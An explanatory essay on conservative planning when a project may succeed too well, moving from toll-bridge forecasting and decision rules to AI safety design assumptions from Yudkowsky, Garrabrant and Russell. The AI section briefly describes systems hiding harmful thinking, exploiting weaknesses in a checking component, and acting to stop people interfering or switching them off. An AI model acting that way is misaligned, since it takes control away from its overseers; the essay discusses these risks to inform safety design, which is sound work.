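# Conservative Planning When a Project May Succeed Too Well

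## What does a cautious assumption look like when the danger is success?

Conservative planning means choosing assumptions that keep a plan sound even if its forecast is wrong. In business and public works, this usually means assuming less success, such as fewer customers or a later opening. In safety work, it can mean assuming more success, because safeguards that suit a modest result may fail under a large one. A single project can need both kinds of assumption.

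*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a near-book-length study of how to build AI that benefits people, published by the non-profit Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It uses a toll bridge to show how a cautious assumption depends on what is being planned. To be cautious when estimating revenue, the bridge's owners should halve the expected number of drivers. Engineers deciding how strong to make the bridge should instead multiply the expected number by ten and assume that most of the vehicles are fifteen-ton trucks.

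A bridge's owners halve the traffic estimate because too high a figure could leave them unable to repay their lenders. The engineers multiply it because too low a figure could lead to a collapse. Nobody has to believe that either figure is accurate. But if the engineers used the owners' figure because it seemed conservative, the bridge would be safe only while traffic stayed low.

Halving the traffic forecast is harsh but realistic. Harvey's *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* (2019), a review for an Australian government research bureau, covers 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels. Their first-year traffic was 23% below forecast on average, and the ratio of actual to forecast traffic had a standard deviation of 0.26. Half the forecast is about one standard deviation below that average, so if the ratios roughly follow a bell curve, about one project in seven does worse.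 But assuming less traffic is not a safe rule even for forecasters. *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, a review for an American highway research programme, NCHRP, puts most results for untolled roads at 3% to 11% above forecast. The difference may arise because authorities build toll roads only when the forecast looks strong, which lets over-optimistic forecasts through.

The tenfold load is mostly for effect. In the example from Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006), an engineer using a safety factor of 2 makes a bridge strong enough for twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. The adjustment is in the same direction, though, which is what matters here.

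### Delivery, parts and load

People who call a plan prudent may have quite different worries in mind. The most familiar is that the project will come late, cost too much or do less than its backers hoped. There is plenty of evidence for this worry. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, whose 2002 figures appear in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016), found average cost overruns of 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* requires officials appraising a project to correct for their own optimism by adjusting its estimated cost, benefits and duration based on how similar projects turned out. These corrections make the expected success smaller, later or more expensive.

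Prudence about parts is the worry that a component will break. Hansson's example is the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in a copper canister, packs clay around the canister and buries it in deep rock. If one barrier fails, the others should suffice. The planners are guarding against a flaw in the barriers, though they may have correctly foreseen how much waste there will be and how long it must stay put.

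Caution about load starts from the opposite assumption, that everything works and people then use it more heavily than anyone expected. The measures that help with the other two worries may do little here. A contingency fund does not strengthen a bridge deck. A backup pump takes over when the first one breaks, but even running together the two are little help against a flood ten times larger than their combined capacity.

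Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to compensate for. The first is loads higher than foreseen. The others are material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The engineer of the toll bridge is therefore following ordinary practice. Yudkowsky pointed out that the cautious assumption reverses between forecasting and safety, and engineers have made the safety version of it since at least the 1860s, when a German railway engineer recommended a safety factor of 2 for tension.

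### Predictions and assumptions

This reversal is easy to miss because "conservative" has two meanings. A conservative prediction is kept modest to avoid overclaiming, while a conservative assumption keeps a plan safe if the forecast is wrong in the more harmful direction. A company may reasonably predict that its new product will have only modest effects. But if it builds safeguards that work only when the effects are modest, its customers' safety depends on that prediction being right.

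A naval engineer can accept the prediction that a ship will float and still plan on the assumption that it will sink. The *Titanic* had a hull with sixteen compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson asks what an engineer should do if a shipbuilder now made a far better case for leaving out lifeboats, with a convincing design, a tiny calculated chance of sinking, and an estimated lifeboat cost of more than a billion dollars per life they could be expected to save. Hansson would keep the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous.

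Distinguishing a modest forecast from a safe plan should help people who leave an extreme outcome out of their plans because they have confused the two. It will not settle the disagreement with people who leave the outcome out because they think abstract arguments for it do not count until there is direct evidence. They have not misused the word "conservative", and the dispute with them is about what counts as evidence. People can also abuse the distinction by calling any alarming scenario a "conservative assumption" to excuse it from having to be plausible. An assumption does not need to be likely, but somebody should be able to say why it is worth preparing for.

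### What a plan is ready for

A *planning baseline* is the future an organisation decides it must be ready for. In a careful organisation, it often differs from the forecast. A host who expects eight guests but cooks for twelve has a forecast of eight and a baseline of twelve.

Niantic, the maker of the phone game Pokémon GO, prepared for far more traffic than it forecast and still fell short. *Bringing Pokémon GO to life on Google Cloud* (Stone, 2016) describes the launch from the perspective of Google, which supplied the computing power. The teams set a target for player traffic and a worst case of about five times that target, but traffic reached fifty times the target. Niantic executive Keslin explained in DatacenterDynamics' *Keeping Pokémon Go going* that the company had paid for enough capacity to handle the worst case. Niantic had expected Australia and New Zealand to supply 4% of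 its forecast traffic, but after one day they were using half of the worst-case capacity.

Google added capacity, and the engineers worked through a series of stability problems. Before the game launched in Japan, they provisioned ample capacity and changed parts of the system. That launch drew three times as many new players as the American one but passed without incident. Niantic could learn this way because its early shortfall mostly meant that the game ran badly for a while, and it could get extra servers quickly. A bridge owner who discovers on opening day that the deck is too weak cannot strengthen it as quickly.

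Governments set baselines too. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, advises officials to test proposals that end before 2040 against 2°C of global warming, and those that run to 2040 or later against both 2°C and 4°C. This advice is not a forecast that warming will reach 4°C. The manual gives new infrastructure a horizon of sixty years, so a road that opens now should be tested against both levels of warming.

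A *design load* is the heaviest use that builders intend a structure or system to withstand. A lift's passenger limit, for example, depends on its design load. The Golden Gate Bridge came close to its design load, or passed it, in May 1987, when its managers closed the road to cars and invited people to walk across for its fiftieth anniversary. Up to 200,000 people had walked across over twelve hours in 1937. According to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Golden Gate Bridge Anniversaries*, the organisers expected fewer this time because the walk would last only four hours. The Federal Highway Administration's *Golden Gate Bridge* puts the expected crowd at 50,000 and the actual one at 800,000, of whom perhaps 300,000 got onto the bridge. The deck, which normally arches upward, flattened under their weight.

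Sources give different limits for the bridge, so they disagree on how close the crowd came to overloading it. The bridge's chief engineer, Dan Mohn, made a quick estimate during the party of about 5,400 pounds per foot where the crowd was thickest. In the Los Angeles Times' *Celebrants Test Design of Golden Gate Bridge*, he compared this with the 7,700 pounds that the designers had allowed for in high winds and an earthquake. However, the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Length, Width, Height, Weight* lists a live load capacity (the weight of whatever crosses the bridge) of 4,000 pounds per foot, which Mohn's estimate exceeds by about a third. Charles Seim, a former state bridge engineer, put the maximum design load at 5,700 pounds and reportedly thought that the crowd was exceeding it. He was not worried, because even at 5,700 pounds the cables would be under only 40% of the stress at which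 they start to yield.

That spare strength is a *safety margin*, the gap between what a system's makers expect it to face and what it can withstand. Engineers sometimes use the term more narrowly for a reserve that they add, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft, and speak of a safety factor when they multiply or divide. Limits on food additives are a familiar example of dividing. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces the practice to two American government toxicologists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, who proposed in 1954 that the acceptable daily intake of an additive should be a hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. The usual explanation today for the factor of 100 is that people may be ten times more sensitive than the animals, and some people ten times more sensitive than others.

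*Underprepared success* occurs when a project works or spreads beyond its plan and does harm because its safeguards were sized for less. The Golden Gate Bridge's anniversary walk came close to this. The steel was ready for the crowd, but that margin did not make up for inadequate crowd control. The Los Angeles Times' *800,000 Mark Its 50th Birthday* describes how people walking from San Francisco met people walking from the other shore, and the crowd became so dense that some could not move for up to an hour and a half. There were no major injuries, which one of the organisers credited to the crowd's good temper.

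Pokémon GO caused injuries. *Death by Pokémon GO* (Faccio and McConnell, 2018) uses police accident reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, to compare crashes before and after the game came out. Crashes, injuries and deaths rose disproportionately near the spots where people could play while driving. The paper estimates that this cost the county between $5.2 million and $25.5 million over 148 days. Its estimate for the whole United States, $2.0 billion to $7.3 billion, is less reliable because it scales up from a single county.

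Popularity clearly mattered, since a game with few players would have caused few traffic crashes. But police reports cannot show whether Niantic had planned its precautions for a smaller game, and extra servers would not have kept drivers' eyes on the road. Load here includes the ways a large public uses a product as well as how much they use it. Yudkowsky's engineers allowed for both when they assumed there would be trucks as well as more cars.

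### The same question in AI

Yudkowsky introduced the bridge to argue that AI designers should plan for a far more powerful system than they may expect to get. The debate that followed uses several specialized terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching people at most work. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people call it fast if it takes months or less. In 2001, Yudkowsky instead called a takeoff slow if it took months or years and "hard" if it took weeks or hours.

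Predictions and assumptions are especially easy to confuse when they concern timelines. A forecaster who does not want to overclaim will tend to name a late date, but someone who must finish safeguards before the system arrives is safer assuming an early one.

Always assuming the largest and earliest success is a poor approach, because reserves tie up resources even when nobody needs them. Hansson points out that a tree with a very sturdy trunk survives storms but may lose the competition for light to taller, more slender neighbours. Yudkowsky favoured generous overdesign but also warned that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve. A planner therefore needs to decide when to prepare for runaway success.

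## How can a planner tell which way to err?

A planner who must choose one number, such as the traffic a bridge should be able to carry, will almost certainly choose one that is too high or too low. Which way to lean depends on which mistake would do more harm. The loss is *asymmetric* when erring in one direction does more harm than erring equally far in the other. A planner who has a forecast and knows how much harm each kind of error would do can calculate how far to lean.

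The standard example is a newsvendor who orders papers each morning without knowing how many people will want one. The vendor loses money on every unsold paper and misses a sale whenever a customer finds the stand empty. Let c_u be the cost of planning for one unit too few, c_o the cost of planning for one unit too many, and F(q) the probability that demand is q or less.

Suppose the vendor has decided on q papers and wonders whether to order one more. With probability F(q) nobody wants it, and the vendor loses c_o. With probability 1 − F(q) somebody does, and the vendor avoids losing c_u. The extra paper is worth ordering as long as

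c_u × (1 − F(q)) > c_o × F(q).

As the order grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The vendor should stop when they are equal, which happens when

F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

*Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) calls this fraction the critical quantile. If a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold newspaper, the fraction is three quarters, and the vendor should order enough to meet demand on three days out of four. If the two costs are equal, the best order is the median demand.

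### One forecast, two plans

The toll bridge's owners and engineers can apply this rule to the same forecast. Suppose they agree that median traffic is 10,000 vehicles a day and that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of traffic follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.5. Traffic then has about a two-in-three chance of being between 6,100 and 16,500. Very high traffic is more likely than it would be if traffic itself followed a bell curve, which raises the mean to about 11,300.

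Suppose the owners are deciding how much to borrow, and forecasting too high costs them four times as much per vehicle as forecasting too low. The critical quantile is 1/(1 + 4), so they should plan at the 20th percentile, about 6,600 vehicles. For the engineers, suppose a shortfall in strength costs 99 times as much per vehicle as an excess. They should plan at the 99th percentile, about 32,000 vehicles.

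The engineers' best plan is to build for 32,000 vehicles, almost five times the 6,600 that the owners should borrow against. The engineers' expected loss would be more than eighteen times as high if they built for 6,600, and the owners' would be about thirteen times as high if they borrowed against 32,000. Planning for the median would cost the owners about 40% more than their best plan and the engineers about ten times as much as theirs.

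Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the same quantile for economic forecasts and call the resulting prediction biased because its errors do not average to zero. Both bridge figures are biased in that technical sense, but the owners and engineers have the same beliefs about traffic, and neither group is slanting the evidence. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the whole probability distribution as the forecast, and the choice of any single number from it as a decision that should reflect the consequences of being wrong. Since 6,600 and 32,000 are two planning baselines drawn from one forecast, there is no point in arguing over which is more realistic.

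A planner who knows less should also err further on the safer side. If better traffic surveys halved sigma to 0.25, the owners' figure would rise to about 8,100 and the engineers' would fall to about 17,900.

### Why lenders discount demand

Australian toll roads show how over-forecasting traffic can hurt lenders. *Travel Demand Forecasts* (Bain, 2016), a presentation by a consultant who had studied toll roads for the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's, compares forecast and actual traffic on several of these roads. Melbourne's CityLink took seven years to reach its forecast. Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel cost more than $1.1 billion, went into receivership in 2010 and sold for $630 million. Brisbane's CLEM7 tunnel went into receivership in 2011, owing banks $1.3 billion. Lenders have little to gain from optimism, because the banks would normally have received only the agreed interest if traffic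 had beaten the forecasts.

They also have reason to think the forecasts they see are too high. PPIAF's *Delusion, Distortion, and Curses* (2016), a brief from a World Bank-linked infrastructure advisory body, lists optimism and deliberate misrepresentation among the causes. Another cause is the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the right to run a road, the one with the highest forecast can afford to offer the most, so the winning forecast tends to be too high even if every bidder was honest. According to Bain, the runners-up's revenue forecasts in the Australian auctions clustered around half of the winner's.

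A lender therefore has two adjustments to make, and Bain recommends correcting for bias before allowing for random error. BITRE (2019), an Australian government research bureau, summarises Standard & Poor's data on 104 toll roads, where first-year traffic averaged 77% of forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If a promoter forecasts 10,000 vehicles, correcting for bias lowers the figure to 7,700. If errors follow a bell curve and over-forecasting costs four times as much as under-forecasting, allowing for random error lowers it further, to about 5,500. Yudkowsky's advice to halve the expected number of drivers gives a similar figure.

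Forecasts made for banks are less inflated than others. *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects* (Lemp and Kockelman, 2009) reviews Standard & Poor's research on this. On average-risk roads, first-year traffic was about 80% of forecast when a bank commissioned the forecast and 65% when someone else did. On high-risk roads, the figures were 70% and 45%. Lemp and Kockelman think this is unsurprising, since banks answer for investors' money while bidders and public agencies may benefit from a high forecast. Lenders also cannot count on traffic catching up soon. Among 25 roads with five years of data, average traffic rose only from 77% of forecast to 79% over that period.

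The lenders' discount doesn't suit every transport project, though. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. Excluding two outliers, rail projects carried an average of 51% fewer passengers than forecast. The 183 road projects, most of them untolled, carried an average of 9.5% more vehicles than forecast. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, some too high and others too low.

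Danish road forecasts underestimated traffic, which is the error that should worry an engineer. Traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters built the fall into their models as a lasting trend. Traffic then boomed, and the average error grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade. Forecasters who had responded to the last shock by predicting less traffic were poorly prepared for the recovery.

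Flyvbjerg and his co-authors recommend reference class forecasting, in which a planner places the new project in the distribution of outcomes from similar past projects. This gives the probabilities that the newsvendor rule needs, but it is more useful to the owners than to the engineers. Among 104 toll roads, about twenty should lie below the 20th percentile, which is enough to estimate it fairly well, but only about one should lie above the 99th. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors accept that their method may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. Trucks, which matter most to the engineers, are also harder to forecast than traffic as a whole. BITRE reports that in the Standard & Poor's data, the ratio of actual to forecast traffic had a standard deviation of 0.33 for trucks and 0.26 for all traffic.

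### Where the rule becomes unreliable

The newsvendor rule requires a usable probability distribution, known costs, and losses that grow roughly in proportion to the error. Of these, known costs may be the easiest to do without. If missing strength costs nine times as much as unused strength, the engineers should build for about 19,000 vehicles. At 99 times they should build for 32,000, and at 999 times for 47,000. So a hundredfold disagreement about costs changes the planned capacity by a factor of about two and a half. This is reassuring for bridge builders, and it also matters for AI, where people disagree enormously about how bad it would be to be underprepared.

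However, those figures depend on the lognormal curve being right far out in its upper tail, where there is almost no data. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf worked out what to do when a planner knows only the mean and variance of demand. For each possible plan, the planner finds the worst distribution with that mean and variance, then picks the plan whose worst case is least bad. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) give Scarf's formula in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*. With the mean and variance of the bridge forecast, it raises the engineers' figure from 32,000 to about 41,000. If missing strength costs 999 times as much as unused strength, the figure rises from 47,000 to about 107,000. The second increase is larger because a plan that guards against more extreme outcomes depends more on the unobserved part of the curve.

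Under Scarf's method, the owners should borrow nothing. One distribution with the right mean and variance has a 22% chance that nobody uses the bridge, which makes any loan too risky. Critics of the method object that such worst cases are unrealistic and lead to poor plans for likelier ones, and they are right about the loan in this example. The case for the method is stronger for the engineers. Das and colleagues mixed a small share of heavy-tailed demand, in which extreme values are much more common, into ordinary distributions. When running out was very costly, the cautious order did better than the order that was best for the original distribution.

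Losses may also not be proportional to the error. A vendor who is ten newspapers short loses ten sales, but a bridge that is slightly too weak may collapse. If any overload destroys the bridge, the engineers should keep adding strength until the cost of the next increment equals the cost of a collapse times the resulting reduction in its probability. Christoffersen and Diebold solve a different case, in which the loss grows roughly exponentially with the size of an error in the dangerous direction and roughly linearly in the other. If the forecast is a bell curve, doubling its standard deviation then quadruples the distance between the best plan and the mean, whereas under the newsvendor rule that distance would only double.

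Irreversible losses are harder to account for. A vendor can run out one day in a hundred without serious harm, because there is another chance to get it right the next day. An authority that built a hundred bridges at the 99th percentile should expect traffic to exceed the plan on about one of them. If that bridge collapsed, most people would conclude that a ratio of 99 had badly understated the cost. The cost of an irreversible loss includes both the wreckage and everything the owner could otherwise have done afterwards. An error that can be fixed quickly deserves a lower figure. Niantic could survive a shortage of servers because it was that kind of error. Before estimating either cost, a planner should find out how quickly and cheaply each mistake could be undone.

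### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People who cannot agree even roughly on a distribution may still be able to list some futures and estimate how each plan would do in them. The table below is an invented example for a bridge, with costs in millions of dollars after subtracting toll income. The light deck is cheap and weak, and the heavy deck is strong from the start. The adaptable deck has foundations that would let the owners strengthen it later. *Regret* is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future would have cost.

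| Plan | Cost if traffic is modest | Cost if traffic is enormous | Expected cost if enormous traffic has a 5% chance | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light deck | 10 | 200 | 19.5 | 200 | 140 |
| Adaptable deck | 25 | 90 | 28.25 | 90 | 30 |
| Heavy deck | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a plan that is worse than another in some futures and better in none. All three decks pass this test. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the hard part is choosing among the plans that pass.

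A planner who minimises *expected loss* weights each cost by its probability, as the newsvendor does, and picks the light deck. This choice is sensible if the 5% is well founded. But it changes once the probability passes 12%, so the calculation is not much help to a planner who made up the 5%.

*Minimax* means choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, which here is the heavy deck. The statistician Abraham Wald thought this reasonable when the planner has no probabilities. But the result depends on which futures the planner includes in the table. Someone can always imagine more traffic, so unless the planner rules out far-fetched futures, minimax can justify almost any expense.

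*Minimax regret* means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the adaptable deck. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, prefers it to minimax for choosing medical treatments with data from randomised trials. It is appealing because regret measures how much the planner loses by not knowing which future is coming. Minimax regret includes the money wasted on a heavy deck if traffic is modest, which minimax leaves out.

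The drawback is that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose an engineer proposes a giant bridge that would cost 120 with modest traffic but only 20 with enormous traffic, because so many drivers would pay tolls. None of the three rules selects it. But adding it lowers the best achievable cost in the enormous future from 60 to 20, which raises the adaptable deck's largest regret to 70 and leaves the heavy deck's at 50. Under the regret rule, the planner should now switch to the heavy deck. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such reversals are very common with rules based on regret and treats them as a failure to meet a basic standard of good choice. Manski does not think they are enough reason to reject the rule. They still give planners a reason to be suspicious when somebody adds an extravagant option late in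 the discussion.

*Robust decision making* is a procedure for exploring plans more than a formula for picking one. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a summary from the research organisation RAND, recommend it when the future is too uncertain for a best estimate to be of much use. Analysts use a computer to test each candidate plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then revise the plan. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions, which may not require better predictions.

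With only two futures, a planner can do the analysis by hand. The light deck has the lowest expected cost if the chance of enormous traffic is below 12%, the adaptable deck between 12% and 54%, and the heavy deck above that. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 12%. If the owners would go bankrupt at any cost over 100, the analysts would also mark the light deck as failing in the enormous future and look for a cheap way to fix it. The procedure still requires judgement about which futures to test and how much failure to accept, but it makes disagreements easier to see and tends to favour plans that people can change later.

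### When neither direction is safe

The owners' decision about how much to borrow and the engineers' decision about how strong to make the bridge are connected, because somebody has to pay for the steel. Suppose each expected daily vehicle supports $3,000 of debt, and each vehicle of daily capacity costs $1,000 to build. If the owners plan for 6,600 vehicles, they can safely borrow about $20 million, but the engineers' bridge for 32,000 vehicles costs $32 million. If the owners borrow the full $32 million, they risk bankruptcy. If they build only what $20 million will buy, traffic has about a one-in-twelve chance of exceeding what the bridge can carry. To avoid both risks, they need money that they do not have to repay out of tolls, or a reliable way to turn vehicles away.

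Bangkok's Skytrain shows how preparing for high demand can damage a project's finances. According to Flyvbjerg and his co-authors, the passenger forecast for the $2 billion railway was two and a half times the actual traffic. The platforms were too long for the shortened trains, many carriages stood idle, and the company got into financial trouble. They also describe British roads that were too small because the traffic forecasts were too low. Enlarging them cost much more than building the extra capacity at the start would have.

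The problem is harder for reservoirs, because a single water level has to serve two purposes. Water stored for a drought takes up the space needed to hold a flood. If the two disasters would be equally costly, the newsvendor rule puts the level in the middle, where the operator is only partly ready for either.

Leaning further in either direction would increase the expected loss, but reducing uncertainty would lower it. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when the forecast is a bell curve, the expected loss under the best plan is proportional to the forecast's standard deviation. The operator could invest in better weather forecasts, or in larger gates that release water quickly enough for the operator to wait for next week's forecast instead of relying on next season's.

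## Why should designers of AI assume it will be stronger than they expect?

Bridge engineers can consult records of past traffic, but AI designers have no comparable record of how capable a new kind of system may become, so they need another way to choose a design load. Yudkowsky proposed one in the 2001 study that introduced the toll bridge. He wanted AI to be "Friendly", meaning it would help people and not harm them, even once it could make plans and carry them out in the real world. Some safeguards work only because an AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Yudkowsky thought these might work at first but would be useless in the long run. He therefore advised designers to think less about an AI that runs a city's traffic and more about one with its own advanced nanotechnology, which could build almost anything without human help.

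He set out the advice as pairs of assumptions, condensed here.

| | Cautious as a forecast | Cautious as a design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and dependent on human help or experience in the world | Fast and self-directed, with no human input |
| Starting point | AI needs nearly human intelligence before its self-improvement takes off | A system without general intelligence can start the process |
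| Takeoff | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| What Friendliness must survive | Minor changes in how the AI thinks | Drastic changes |
| Balance of power | AI has to cooperate with people to succeed and survive | AI has its own nanotechnology and does not need people |
| Mistakes | Someone can always pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no mistake that people cannot recover from |

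Yudkowsky believed some of the assumptions in the right-hand column, since he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. But he also asked designers to prepare for things he did not expect. His default scenario had a single self-improving AI, yet a second table in the study treats a diverse population of AIs as the cautious assumption, because one bad AI among millions could do severe damage. He expected conventional hardware, at least at first, but wanted methods that would still work if chips were faulty. He also wanted designers to assume that they had made fundamental philosophical errors and that an AI could hide harmful thinking from them.

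The assumptions in the tables make more sense as separate tests for a design than as a description of one future. If a single AI became overwhelmingly powerful within hours, for example, a society of millions would have little time to form.

The argument for designing to the right-hand column needs four premises, although Yudkowsky did not set them out in this form:

1. A design that is safe for a strong system is also safe for a weak one.
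2. Failure with a strong system is far worse, and nobody can undo it.
3. Designing for a strong system is affordable.
4. A strong system is not negligibly unlikely.

### Do strong designs suit weak systems?

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with a minivan crossing a bridge built for tanks. An AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably stay Friendly when it runs the traffic lights, but the reverse is doubtful.

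*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) defines a design as robust to *scaling up* if its safety does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to ask what would happen if the AI fully maximised whatever it is trying to achieve. For example, designers might restrict an AI so that the best way to do a task has a side effect they like. A stronger version may find a way around the restrictions and do the task without the side effect.

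A design is robust to *scaling down* if its safety does not depend on the AI being strong enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. If its predictions are perfect, it does nothing they would object to. If they are poor and the AI combines many of them, the errors can multiply until it is in effect pursuing a random goal. Garrabrant doubts that designers can make a weakened system keep working, but thinks they may be able to make it fail gracefully. This problem is easy to overlook. *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, admits that its author had long seen the point of robustness to scaling up but not to scaling down.

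Yudkowsky's own study has more cases in which weak and strong systems need different measures. A very wary morality may not suit a simple tool. A company would not want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs on the grounds that the layoffs might be unFriendly. Some safeguards for strong systems cannot be installed in weak ones. For example, an AI cannot consider whether its programmers made a mistake in its design until it knows that it has a design and where that design came from. Young AIs also need rules that make up for their poor judgement, such as an instruction to wait and be sure. Yudkowsky expected most such rules to stop applying once an AI became superintelligent.

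"Stronger" is also less clear for AI than for bridge traffic. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) rejects a single scale of machine intelligence, since a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. An AI can therefore be stronger than expected in one respect and weaker in another. Garrabrant warns that this can happen within a single system. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems, and the proposer improves faster, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Testing with both parts at full strength would miss this danger.

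So the first premise is false as a general rule, but a narrower one holds: designers should not let safety depend on the AI being weak. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an article on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) turns this into a test in which designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows everything and can bring about any outcome. If it would then do harm, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the scenario. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA learning that an alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket. NASA would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the crash would reveal a more general fault.

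An AI could pass by noticing that it had gained an ability nobody had vetted and pausing until a programmer approved. It would not have to use unlimited power well. Designers would then add a second layer of protection meant for more realistic abilities, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals. This is a better model than the tank bridge because the strong system and the ordinary one get separate protection. But one commenter on Arbital thought it ambitious to demand safety even if one part of a system became all-knowing while the others did not, and doubted that such large gaps would arise unnoticed.

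### What if we succeed?

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks researchers have concentrated on achieving general-purpose AI and seldom asked, "What if we succeed?" The question supports the second premise by explaining why harm should grow with ability, which a comparison of stakes does not do.

In what Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People are bad at stating everything they want. An incomplete objective does little damage in a laboratory or a board game, but the same mistake becomes more dangerous as the machine performs better. A highly competent machine working in the real world might sacrifice whatever its designers forgot to mention, and might act early to stop anyone from interfering.

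In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) looks for a task that people would be happy for a machine to perform no matter how well it did so. This is close to Garrabrant's check for scaling up, but Russell uses it as a starting point for design. His candidate is a machine that must serve people's interests while being explicitly uncertain about what they are. Such a machine has a reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off. Russell also objects to talk of "making AI safe" because it assumes that somebody else delivers a finished system for safety researchers to repair. He compares this to trying to make an alien spaceship safe after it lands.

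It is harder to show that nobody could undo the failure. Operators can switch off a faulty traffic controller and repair it. They might not be able to do this with a much more capable system, particularly if it became that capable before they noticed. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superhuman AI, argues that an AI able to do everything the cleverest people can would not stop at their level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and computers can have far more working memory than brains.

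A commenter on *The Problem* replies that roughly human-level AI may exist for several years before wildly superhuman AI. People could then use the weaker systems to study and guard against the stronger ones, although somebody could also use them to build the stronger ones sooner. Either way, people would have some chance to learn from failures before the stakes were highest. If takeoff is slow, the second premise is therefore much less secure, and Yudkowsky's requirement that the first version have no unrecoverable mistakes may be too strict.

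### Can a 0.1% chance count as much as a certainty?

Yudkowsky compared the stakes numerically. A few million lives depend on the traffic controller, while the strong AI could affect billions. By a strict calculation, a 0.1% chance of the strong AI would deserve as much weight as a 100% chance of the traffic controller. The figures are about right if the worst case kills everyone in both scenarios, because the world had roughly six billion people in 2001, and 0.1% of that is six million. But they overstate the harm the traffic controller could do, since no fault in a city's traffic lights would kill every driver, and they leave out future generations.

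Yudkowsky wrote that he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, and took from the calculation only the qualitative point that planners should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities.

The calculation also leaves out whether preparation would help. Let p be the probability of the strong case, L the loss if it goes wrong, and r the amount by which a year's work would reduce the chance of its going wrong. Let l and s be the corresponding loss and reduction for the weak case. The year is better spent on the strong case if

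p × L × r > (1 − p) × l × s.

Suppose the loss at stake is a thousand times larger if AI turns out strong than if it turns out weak. If the work is equally effective in both cases, preparing for strong AI is the better choice once its probability passes about 0.1%, as Yudkowsky calculated. If nobody knows much about controlling strong systems, so that the work is only a hundredth as effective there, the probability has to pass about 9%.

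Critics worry more generally that multiplying small probabilities by vast stakes would let far-fetched stories govern every decision. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky invented. In the version in EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. However little the victim believes the threat, the mugger can name a number so large that paying seems to have the higher expected value, so anyone who accepts such reasoning without limit can be exploited by whoever makes a large enough claim.

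A 0.1% chance is far too large for Pascal's wager to apply. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes this point about people who think they are falling for the wager because they work on a risk of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. People routinely insure their houses against unlikely fires.

Even much smaller probabilities can justify a precaution that takes little effort. Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, physicists reportedly put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicists did the calculations needed to rule it out, and three of them later wrote a paper about it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules. He thinks Lenat took a tiny but real risk when first switching it on, because nobody then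 knew that such a program could not improve itself without limit. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the possibility. The small chance of disaster was a good reason to spend a few weeks checking, but not to let it dictate every decision.

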